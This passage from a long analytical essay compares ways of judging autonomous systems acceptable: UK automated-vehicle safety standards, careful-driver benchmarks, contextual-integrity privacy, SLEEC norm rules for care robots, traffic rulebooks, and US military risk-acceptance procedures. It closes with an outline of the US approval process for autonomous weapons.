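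Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department replied that British trials will for some time be too small to produce statistically significant results, that crash rates vary by type of road, and that some local police data are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The British death rate supports the Department's point about the size of trials. Koopman and Widen cite a rate of one death per 192 million miles, so a test drive of the kind described earlier would have to cover about 580 million miles without a death, and a car that passed would have matched only the average driver.

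But behaviour is only indirect evidence of safety. The Department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This may not hold, because cars in a fleet share software. Koopman and Widen warn that one defective update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdrew it, whereas human drivers do not all develop the same fault at once. The Act does require the government to monitor the fleet's performance and report on it every year, which should eventually reveal such a problem.

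Under Principle 10, human data used for comparison must come from comparable places and circumstances, and represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The American death rate that Koopman and Widen cite is one per 74 million miles, so a car that only matched it would kill people more than two and a half times as often as British drivers do. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A robotaxi company could therefore look safe by driving on quiet streets and comparing itself with the national average.

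### Reactions to the draft

The trade body techUK supports the draft's narrow scope, its standard and its use of behaviours. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (techUK, 2026), it calls the standard demanding and welcomes its fit with international rules, which makes it cheaper for companies to enter the British market. It also wants further guidance and for regulators to apply the principles flexibly and in context.

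Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, think some of the draft's wording is too weak. Under principle 7, vehicles should be "considerate around" pedestrians, children and disabled people, among others, which they think falls short of the careful and competent standard. They would also require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only "seek" to do so, although they accept that this may be too ambitious at first. Their point about consideration is a good one, because a driver who is considerate enough not to honk at a cyclist may still not leave the space a careful driver would in case the cyclist wobbles.

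Clinch and Chamberlayne also object that the draft omits cyber resilience and data collection. The Department intends to deal with these elsewhere in the regulations. techUK accepts this but has asked for a public guide showing where each concern is covered, so that people don't assume they lack protection because the draft omits something.

Others object to using a human benchmark. According to the Department's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, several respondents argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft. The Department answers that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that many of the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard were already part of careful driving.

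The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The Department for Transport still has to analyse the responses, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act. techUK expects a consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. In 2025 the Department aimed to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

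### One child, four benchmarks

Whether a robotaxi did well or badly in a particular crash can depend on which human driver it is compared with.

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at the 20 mph limit past a primary school while parents drop off their children. A child runs out from between two parked cars, 10 metres ahead. The robotaxi starts to brake after half a second, while an attentive human would need a full second. Either vehicle then slows by 7 metres per second every second. These figures are invented but reasonable for a dry road.

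If *v* is the speed at the start, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *d* the distance to the child, then a car that has begun to brake but cannot stop in time hits her at:

Impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

Twenty miles per hour is about 8.9 metres per second. The robotaxi travels 4.5 metres before it brakes, then hits the child at about 3.5 mph.

| Benchmark | The human driver | What that driver does | The robotaxi's result |
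|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Anyone on the road, including distracted and drunk drivers | If distracted for 1.5 seconds, hits the child at 20 mph | Better |
| Waymo's attentive driver | Unimpaired and always watching the road, at the same 20 mph | Hits the child at about 18 mph | Better |
| Careful and competent driver | Has slowed to 10 mph because of the school | Stops about 4 metres short | Worse |
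| UN rules | "Competent and careful" | Depends on how the tester represents care | Undecided |

The average-driver benchmark is based on crash rates over many miles, so the distracted driver in the table is only an illustration. This benchmark is the easiest to beat because the average includes people who should not be driving.

The robotaxi company Waymo also uses a stricter model, NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Koopman (2026) explains in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers how a driver reacts once the hazard is visible, but not whether the driver should have slowed down beforehand. Waymo compared its car with a model driver in this way after the car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Koopman replied that children running out from between vehicles are an ordinary part of a school drop-off.

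Koopman accepts that such models are useful, and a robotaxi with slow reactions would certainly be worse. But fast reactions are only part of careful driving. He told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The robotaxi in the example could have stopped within 4 metres at 10 mph.

UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which governments adopted in June 2026, could support either verdict. The Department for Transport quotes it as requiring safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver", and expected it to come into force in early 2027. UN News (2026) shortened the quoted phrase to "a competent human driver". The omission is important because a driver can be competent at braking hard without being careful enough to slow down early.

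An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, shows how testers can leave out this part of the standard. It covers automated lane keeping and also used a careful and competent driver as its benchmark. To make that testable, its drafters used two simulated drivers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes one of them as based on reaction time. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the simulated driver's performance separates the collisions a system should prevent from those it could not. The method was not designed for streets outside schools, but if a tester applied a reaction-time model there and started it at 20 mph, the simulated human would hit the child too, and the tester would class the collision as unpreventable.

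### Deciding beforehand how careful to be

The careful and competent standard gives the most sensible answer in the school example, but it is harder to program. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay from the driving automation newsletter Changing Lanes, is sympathetic to such a standard but points out that two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong. After a crash, a court can decide whether a human driver's speed was acceptable, but a programmer has to choose a speed beforehand.

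Hindsight is also a risk, because after almost any crash somebody can name a speed that would have prevented it. The robotaxi in the example would have stopped in time at 19 mph, so a lawyer could argue that it was going 1 mph too fast. If the child had run out 8 metres ahead, 19 mph would have been too fast as well. A company that expected to lose every such argument might keep its cars away from schools, hospitals and busy streets.

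Changing Lanes replies that one can see without hindsight that a street full of double-parked cars and children calls for caution. Aviation and medicine also judge professionals' decisions after accidents without blaming them for every bad outcome. The essay recommends fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during drop-off and active construction sites. Elsewhere, regulators would promise in advance not to treat every injury as proof of fault, and would examine what the car perceived and how it responded.

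*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) outlines a way to assess driving behaviour as a whole, because existing virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions. Fixed rules are a workable compromise, but each one replaces some of the judgement that made the careful human attractive as a benchmark. A 10 mph limit at school drop-off time is easy to program and check, but it would also apply on a school holiday unless somebody remembered to write an exception.

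A different objection is that a human benchmark excuses too much. A careful driver may fail to see a cyclist in her blind spot, but that does not excuse a car with sensors all round. Negligence law can partly deal with this, since it requires people with special knowledge to use it. A driver who knows that a child is hiding behind a parked car must drive accordingly, and a court could expect the same of a car that has detected one. This works well for small differences in ability, but when a machine can do something no person has ever done, there is no careful person to compare it with.

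### Jobs that no human could do

Few people would object to a police officer standing at a station entrance to look for a missing teenager. A network of cameras with facial recognition could look for the teenager at every station and on every street at once, and could also record where everyone else went. Each camera might do only what a careful officer would do in its place. But no officer can follow every face in a city, so asking what a careful officer would do doesn't limit how many people the system may follow.

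The cost of staff used to limit how many people a police force could follow. If it takes ten officers to follow one person around the clock, a force of 2,000 can follow at most 200 people, even if it does nothing else. It has to choose them carefully, and a rule against following a million people is unnecessary because the force couldn't do it.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with cars. Each of the robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco may have done what a cautious driver would do when unsure. A human driver controls only one car, so her behavior is little help in deciding how to manage a fleet.

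A defender of the careful-human view could instead compare a city-wide camera network to a careful police chief, who decides where to send her officers and whether a case justifies following someone. This comparison is better because she also has to justify how many people are under surveillance. But no police chief had this power until recently, so there is little established practice to learn from. People also accept a chief's decisions partly because she acts under the law and answers to somebody for them, and that reason is closer to the authority view.

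Another possibility is to limit the machine to human scale, so that the force in the example could use its cameras to follow at most 200 people. That would preserve the privacy people had when they could visit a clinic or a political meeting and expect that nobody was keeping a record. But the old limit was a side effect of wages, and nobody chose it as the right amount of surveillance. Richer cities would get more surveillance because they can pay for more officers. The limit might also prevent the police from searching a whole city for the missing teenager.

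Jurors can judge what a reasonable driver would do because most of them have driven a car or at least sat in one. But none of them has watched a whole city, so if they were asked what a careful officer who sees and remembers everything would do, their answers would mostly reflect what they already thought about privacy.

The most defensible reply is to narrow the claim to individual encounters, where the careful human remains a good standard even if no human does the machine's whole job. An officer who thinks she recognises a wanted man should check who he is before she arrests him, and the police should do at least as much when a camera reports a match. Deciding how many people the cameras may follow requires a different standard.

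## The view that acceptable means keeping the norms of the setting

On the norm-keeping view, an autonomous system behaves acceptably if it keeps the social, legal and ethical norms of the place where it works. For example, someone may object to police cameras following everyone through a city because she believes the police should not record the movements of people they don't suspect of anything. A norm like this can settle whether the cameras are acceptable, even if they are not dangerous and the officers are not careless.

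Some conduct is wrong even when it injures nobody. Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient her pregnancy test result and reads it aloud in a full waiting room. The result is correct and nobody is harmed, so a risk calculation would show no problem, but the robot should have read the result in a private consulting room. A careful nurse would have taken the patient aside, but only because she knows what she may say in front of other people. A defender of norm-keeping can argue that we trust careful people because they keep the norms, so engineers may as well work from the norms directly.

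To study how these norms vary, the psychologist Bertram Malle, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues showed people pictures of everyday places, such as a library and a boardroom, and asked what a person there may, should or must not do. People tended to agree about any one place but named largely different norms for different places. A robot therefore can't follow the same list of norms everywhere. The answers show only what people think the norms are, and people may break norms they say others should follow.

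### Who may receive a street image

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applies this idea to privacy. Under her theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is acceptable when it follows the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by five facts: who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or under a court order. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

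Take a driverless taxi whose cameras record a woman crossing the road outside a clinic. The company later gives the image to the police.

| | Used for driving | Passed to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The taxi's cameras | The taxi company |
| Recipient | The taxi's driving software | A police force |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Her position and movement | Her face, the place and the time |
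| Terms | Used to avoid hitting her, then deleted | Stored, and handed over on request |

The woman would expect the first flow and presumably want it. The second differs in everything except whom the image is about. Contextual integrity explains why she might reasonably object to the second flow, even though she was in a public street throughout. Someone who thinks people have no privacy in public would treat the two flows alike.

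The terms matter a great deal. If a man was stabbed outside the clinic and a court orders the company to hand over ten seconds of footage, the flow resembles what shops already do with their security cameras. A standing arrangement to send the police every image does not. (Some laws go further and ban certain kinds of biometric surveillance.)

The theory is hard to apply to robotaxis because they are new, and few settled norms exist for what they film. One could borrow the norms for taxi drivers, who may tell the police what they saw, but a taxi driver doesn't remember every face he passed that month. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established practice as a warning, but then asks whether the new flow of information serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A clinic exists to treat people, and some patients would stay away if they thought the police would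 learn of their visit, so the standing arrangement looks hard to justify.

The same questions help with the delivery drone that films gardens. It may need the pictures to avoid a washing line, but its operator doesn't need to keep or sell them for that purpose.

### From a principle to a rule for a robot

A robot cannot act on an instruction to "respect autonomy". *SLEEC rules* are meant to solve this problem by stating social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms as precise requirements. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe the process from the first discussion of principles to the testing of a design. Their example is a prototype home-care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help if she falls. The project team chose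 these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

The process starts with a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users. They choose the principles that matter for this robot, one of which is the user's autonomy. They then look for a *proxy*, which is something the robot can detect that stands in for the principle. Here the proxy is the user's assent, which the robot checks by voice recognition. From this they write a rule:

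*When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.*

The researchers call the "unless" clause a *defeater* because it overrides the basic rule when its condition holds. Another rule in the set requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

Next, software translates the rules into a formal language that represents the order and timing of events, then searches for situations in which the robot cannot obey both. It finds a conflict when the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later. The fire rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids any call until four minutes have passed. (The paper gives the ban as four minutes in the rule and three in the discussion, but the rules conflict either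 way.) Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to report the fire.

This resolves the conflict, but the robot may now call an ambulance one minute after the user told it not to, even when there is no fire. It would be better to lift the ban only when the smoke alarm sounds, and Calinescu and colleagues do give the fire rule priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules in operation. People still have to decide which norm to relax, and by how much, even though software can detect the conflict.

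A second tool examines the whole set of rules together and finds a worse problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the fall rule prevents the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. Comparing rules in pairs would miss this, because the fault lies in a single rule. The tool checks the rules against a list of things the robot must remain able to do, so it detects the fault only if someone has included getting help for an unconscious person. Calinescu and colleagues add a condition that a refusal counts only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

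The last step is to verify that a proposed design obeys the rules. In one design, the engineers had mistakenly given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The verification software found a sequence of events that breaks the fall rule, which gives the robot four minutes to call. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and another two to get her assent and call.

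Such a check is much better than relying on a test run to include a fall during dinner, but it applies to a model of the robot. If the real robot mishears "no" as "yes", it will call the ambulance against the user's wishes even though it is following a verified rule.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Everyday norms have exceptions, and those exceptions have their own exceptions. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) analyse a rule for how a nursing-home robot should respond when a resident asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

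"Unless" is less precise than it seems. If Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, we know that she attends when she is not in Rome. We don't know that she misses it when she is, since she might join by video. Troquard and colleagues therefore want every exception to come with an "in which case" that states what the robot must do. They can then translate the rule into ordinary logic, where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if so, then":

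- asked ∧ dressed → open the curtains
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬highly distressed → leave them closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ highly distressed → open the curtains

These three lines cover every case in which she asks, and no case falls under two of them.

The order of the exceptions also matters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the last exception that holds takes priority. The robot supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient has done fewer repetitions of an exercise than expected, the robot encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks on a screen how he is. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. A patient in pain may meet all three conditions, and because the exception for physical problems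 comes last, the robot alerts a nurse instead of encouraging him.

De Sanctis and colleagues also let designers give a rule a *scope*, which limits it to one setting, such as a hospital or a restaurant, or to certain hours. The exercise rule, for example, applies only during training time. Adding a scope is about the most direct way to build an application context into a machine.

Another complaint is that the conditions are too crude. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) point out that "dressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree, and that people judge them differently. They would let each resident score her clothes from 0 to 1 and set a threshold for being dressed. In their example the threshold is 0.8, a T-shirt scores 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8. This resident counts as dressed in a nightgown, or in a T-shirt and trousers together, but not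 in a T-shirt alone. Someone who would hate the neighbours to see her in a nightgown could give it a lower score.

It seems right to leave this choice to the person behind the curtains. Distress is harder to judge, because Assadi and Inverardi would have the robot infer it from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. Such a system might classify a frightened resident as calm if she takes tablets that slow her heart, while a nurse who saw her face would recognise her fear.

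### Selecting the traffic rules that apply

Roads are an easier setting than nursing homes because governments have already written down many of the norms. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) present RoTRA in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. This program gives a driverless car the rules of the UK Highway Code that apply at a given moment. They went through all 307 rules and wrote 313 that a computer can use. Some of the original rules had to be split, and others are irrelevant to a driverless car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility.

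The car describes its situation to RoTRA in three parts:

1. The *context* is either standard driving or an emergency, which is a much narrower meaning than that of application context.
2. The *beliefs* are what the car's software takes to be true, for example that the light ahead is red.
3. The *intentions* are what the car is about to do, for example approach the light.

Every rule in the program has the same three parts, plus a list of actions. A rule *r* applies in a situation *s* when the contexts match and *s* includes everything that *r* requires:

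context(r) = context(s), beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s), and intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s)

One half of the rule on fog lights requires the belief that visibility is seriously reduced, and the other half requires the belief that it is clear. When a car leaves a bank of fog with its fog lights still on, only the second half matches, and RoTRA returns the instruction that the car must turn them off. The method depends on the car being right about its surroundings, because a car that has not detected the fog clearing will not receive the instruction.

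RoTRA labels each action "must" if it has legal backing and "should" if the Code only recommends it. Collenette and colleagues used simple simulated cars to test what difference this makes. One car obeyed both kinds of instruction, and another, which they call "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the legal ones. Both stopped at red lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and cut in front of oncoming traffic when it turned right. Collenette and colleagues would fail it in a driving test.

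The three grid-world scenarios illustrate how much of good driving the Code treats as advice, though they can't show how real cars would behave. British law also requires drivers to be considerate. Collenette and colleagues think this requirement is too vague to program directly and suggest that the Code's more specific recommendations can partly substitute for it.

Following the rules exactly can also look odd. The Code permits a car to drive at night without headlights under street lighting, which would alarm most people who encountered it. RoTRA therefore only advises the car, which may do more than the rules require.

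RoTRA also doesn't check whether the rules it returns conflict. In the Code's implicit ranking, a police officer directing traffic overrides a temporary sign, a temporary sign overrides a permanent one, and any sign overrides the everyday rules. RoTRA doesn't represent this ranking, so the car has to choose which rule to follow.

### Ranking the rules

Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced *rulebooks* in 2019 to deal with such conflicts. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines a rule as a function that scores how badly an action breaks it, with zero for full compliance. The designer ranks the rules by importance but may leave some unranked against each other, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals. Action *x* is at least as good as action *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does,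 there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly.

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is empty. Three rules apply: leave the cyclist enough space, do not cross the line, and do not delay traffic. The designer ranks the cyclist's space above the other two rules but does not rank those two against each other.

| Action | Shortfall in the cyclist's space | Distance over the line | Delay |
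|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 60 seconds |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 metres | 0 | 0 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 1.5 metres | 0 |

Squeezing past is worse than both alternatives because it breaks the most important rule. It avoids the delay and doesn't cross the line, but neither advantage can make up for that. Staying behind and passing wide are incomparable, because each is better on one of the two unranked rules. The car stays behind if the designer ranks the line above delay, and passes wide if she ranks them the other way round.

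A more common approach is to give every rule a weight and add up the penalties. With weights, a long enough delay would justify squeezing past the cyclist, whereas a rulebook forbids it however long the queue gets. But a rulebook sometimes doesn't determine what the car should do, and the car still has to do something.

### Experts on the cyclist and the line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put almost the same case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The specialists were mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, and twelve worked in universities. They watched a video in which an automated car carrying a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into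 it.

Several of the experts thought the car should overtake the cyclist. They argued that staying behind would disrupt traffic, that a car following closely for a long time makes a cyclist nervous, and that frustrated passengers might take the wheel. One said that not overtaking when the other lane was empty would look "stupid" to human drivers. Only one expert stated outright that the car should stay behind, and she or he was the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles.

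Suryana and colleagues asked the experts what would happen next, and only some volunteered an opinion on what ought to happen. They also found their first participants through their own professional networks. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how specialists reason than of how many hold each opinion.

In their more general answers, some experts said that obeying traffic law is a strict moral baseline, partly because other people can predict a car that follows the rules. Another expert thought that stopping at a red light when nothing is coming shows integrity and respect for shared norms. Others treated traffic laws as guidelines that a car could set aside for safety or fairness. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts put safety first almost without exception and saw legal compliance as conditional.

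Part of the disagreement was about the facts of the setting. One British consultant expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Others assumed that the law forbade it and that the passenger would have to take control. A car that crossed from a jurisdiction that allows this into one that forbids it would need a different rule for the same road marking.

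### A ranking does not settle how much risk to take

Even designers who agree on a ranking may choose different actions, because a car has to act before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to cover this. For each rule, the designer chooses a *risk measure*, which turns the possible outcomes into a single number, and a threshold below which the risk does not count:

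Violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a group of people walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows down at all, there is a further 9 in 1,000 chance that somebody crosses, thinking the car is giving way. Gentle braking therefore makes a collision ten times as likely, though at a somewhat lower speed. Hard braking would lead even more people to step into the road, but the car would stop in time.

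The rules rank avoiding pedestrians first, keeping to the lane second, and traffic flow and passenger comfort below both. The ranking stays the same in every row of the table.

| How the designer treats risk | Preferred action |
|---|---|
| Disregards a collision with a probability of 1 in 1,000 | Keep going |
| Accepts no chance of a collision and no drift from the lane | Brake hard and stop |
| Accepts no chance of a collision but allows 1 metre of drift | Keep the speed and move over |
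| Looks only at the worst case, tolerates an impact at about 30 mph but not at 34, and allows no drift | Slow down gently |

Each of the four actions is best under some setting, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that no single one is best for everybody. The probabilities are made up. If they were real, the first row would be an appalling policy, since a fleet that passed 1,000 such groups should be expected to hit someone. The example also leaves out oncoming traffic, even though Wongpiromsarn based it on a crash in Romania in which a Tesla, swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road, hit an oncoming car.

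Norms can't easily replace risk limits, because even a clear norm can leave open how much risk is acceptable. "Do not hit pedestrians" is clear, but a car that avoided any chance of hitting one could hardly drive along a street with a pavement. The designer still has to decide how small a chance is small enough, which is the question the risk-limit view tries to answer.

### When the local custom is bad

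On an American highway with a 65 mph limit, most drivers may be doing 80. Wongpiromsarn notes that a driverless car could raise the risk of a crash either by keeping to the limit or by matching the traffic. The law and the custom are both norms of that road, so an instruction to keep the norms doesn't determine which speed the car should drive.

One reply is that law should outrank custom. In 2022 Tesla had to recall software that let its cars roll slowly through some stop signs, as many American drivers do. But a strict ranking is too simple for the highway. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it, but would let a car depart from the speed limit to match the surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. These views are consistent, but the expert is using safety to choose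 between law and custom.

Unjust customs are a more serious problem. If the guards in a shopping centre have always followed teenagers from one ethnic minority around the shops, a security robot that learned the norms by watching the guards would do the same. It might never touch anyone, and the shopkeepers might think it behaved very well.

Defenders of norm-keeping can answer that a habit is different from a norm. Many of the guards would probably deny that they are supposed to treat these teenagers differently, and the law in many countries forbids it. The robot's designers should therefore ask people what is right in the setting, as Malle and Scheutz did, and should include the teenagers. This answer deals with customs that people follow without endorsing.

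It does not help when most people in a place sincerely endorse an unjust rule. The defender then has to appeal to something wider than the setting, such as human rights, and accept that local norms must sometimes be overridden. This limits the view but does not defeat it, since a robot can follow local practice on how close to stand or whether to knock and still refuse to discriminate. SLEEC rules already allow for this, because Calinescu and colleagues start from international principles and binding law as well as local expectations.

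### Who writes the norms down

Someone must also turn vague norms into exact ones. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a German traffic rule that drivers moving left to overtake must not endanger anyone coming up behind. Researchers who wanted to express this rule in logic first had to decide what "endanger" means. For a driverless car, the company that sells it may make that decision.

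Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, has published five rules that interpret the duty to take reasonable care. They include not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited, and they come with mathematical definitions of terms such as a safe following distance. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that the rules are designed more to keep a vehicle from causing accidents than to avoid accidents altogether. A company has an interest in that distinction because it pays for the crashes that are its fault.

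Defenders of norm-keeping can reply, as defenders of risk limits do, that a written figure is open to challenge. If a human driver thinks a half-second gap is reasonable, nobody finds out until he crashes. This reply works only if the company publishes its definitions and outsiders have some power to change them.

Calinescu and colleagues would involve the affected people from the start and abandon the project if those people cannot agree on the rules. They count cancellation as a good outcome because it keeps a system that would violate people's norms from reaching them. But they acknowledge that values often conflict, that people interpret them differently, and that the field still needs methods for negotiating an agreed ranking of values. Giving everyone a veto would also create unfairness. If the manager of a care home objected to a rule that all the residents wanted, the residents would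 have to go without the robot.

Sometimes the person affected can choose for herself. A resident can decide what counts as dressed in her own bedroom, and perhaps whether the robot should call an ambulance when she has told it not to, even if her daughter would rather it always called. The woman outside the clinic cannot choose for herself, because a taxi company cannot follow a different rule for each person who walks past its cars. Someone has to decide for all of them whether the police may have the pictures.

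## The view that an accountable authority decides what the mission justifies

On the authority view, an outcome is acceptable if a person or body with the right to decide has examined the risks, judged that the mission justifies them, and agreed to answer for the result. For the taxi company's pictures, a judge could decide on behalf of everyone who walks past the clinic and would have to give reasons.

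Armed forces and space agencies rely on this view because their missions vary so widely in value. EASA's method assigns the same ground risk class to a drone carrying antivenom to a snakebite victim and a drone filming a wedding, if the drones are alike and fly over the same people. Someone who knew the purpose of each flight might accept more risk for the antivenom delivery.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose an army has driverless supply trucks that could replace human drivers on a road where ambushes kill four drivers every six months. Another six months of testing would find a fault that would otherwise kill one person. An engineer who asked only whether the trucks met their risk limit might keep them in testing. An officer who was also responsible for the drivers would probably send the trucks now, because waiting would prevent one death but allow four others.

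That calculation is easy because both sides are measured in lives. It gets harder if the one person is a child who lives beside the road, or if the trucks carry ammunition to a unit that must otherwise retreat. No formula converts a retreat into a number of deaths. Defenders of the authority view conclude that a named person who knows the facts should weigh these things and answer for the decision, since a person, unlike a truck, can be dismissed or court-martialed.

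### How the US military accepts a risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a procedure for US military equipment in which engineers estimate the risk and an official decides whether to accept it. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation".

The engineers first grade how severe an accident could be. An accident belongs in a category if it meets the criterion in either column of this table, or if it causes environmental damage on a similar scale.

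| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

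They then choose a probability level, from Frequent (likely to happen often in the life of one item) to Improbable (generally less than one chance in a million). The two grades together give a risk level.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
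| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's 2015 acquisition rules, a program manager, who runs a single project, could accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks went to a program executive officer, who oversees several projects. High risks went to the acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service, such as the Army. The department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) has since replaced that part of the rules.

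Suppose one of the driverless trucks might fail to detect a soldier kneeling at the roadside and hit them. The accident could kill, so its severity is Catastrophic. If the engineers think it is unlikely but possible during the life of a truck, its probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. Under the 2015 rules, a program executive officer had to accept this risk before the truck went near any soldiers. The standard also requires formal agreement from a representative of equivalent rank for the future users.

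The engineers have to try to reduce the risk first, starting with the most effective measures. Ideally they would choose a design without the hazard, for example by delivering the supplies by air. If they can't, they could lower the truck's top speed, then add automatic brakes, then a warning horn. Training soldiers to keep off the road comes last, and the standard discourages relying on training and signs alone when an accident could kill someone. Cost limits how far the engineers must go, as it does under ALARP, but so do the schedule and the truck's performance.

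If better sensors make the accident Improbable, the risk falls to Medium and the program manager can accept it. He also has to account for the project's costs and deadlines, which gives him a reason to prefer the lower grade. Failure data would make the grade harder to fudge, but where there are none, the standard lets engineers grade from verbal descriptions. However, a hazard that could kill somebody stays at Medium or above until the engineers eliminate it.

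Engineers can rarely estimate how often a new program will fail, so for software the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. The top category, "autonomous", covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else could reliably detect a fault and intervene in time. If such software could cause a Catastrophic or Critical accident, the project must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the project leaves any of this out, it must record a High risk, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

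After the equipment enters service, accident reports may show that a risk is greater than first thought, and the right official then has to accept the revised risk. The government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system, so an investigator can find out years later who accepted the risk and on what evidence.

In September 2023 the Department amended the standard to cover civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that developers must now identify requirements for limiting such harm along with older requirements, such as noise limits. The policy behind the change called for features such as a way to abort an attack after launch and an explosive yield that can be reduced. In June 2026 a commercial catalogue still listed this version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current.

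### Approving weapons that choose their own targets

MIL-STD-882E covers accidents, which it defines as unintentional, so the table does not include the death of an enemy soldier the weapon's operator aimed at. Autonomy adds the risk that a weapon will attack an unintended target. US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is meant to make such attacks less likely and limit their consequences.

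The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains the directive's main distinction. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. For example, a missile that follows the tank a soldier chose is semi-autonomous, while a drone that patrols a valley and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous.

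The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before it enters service, the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

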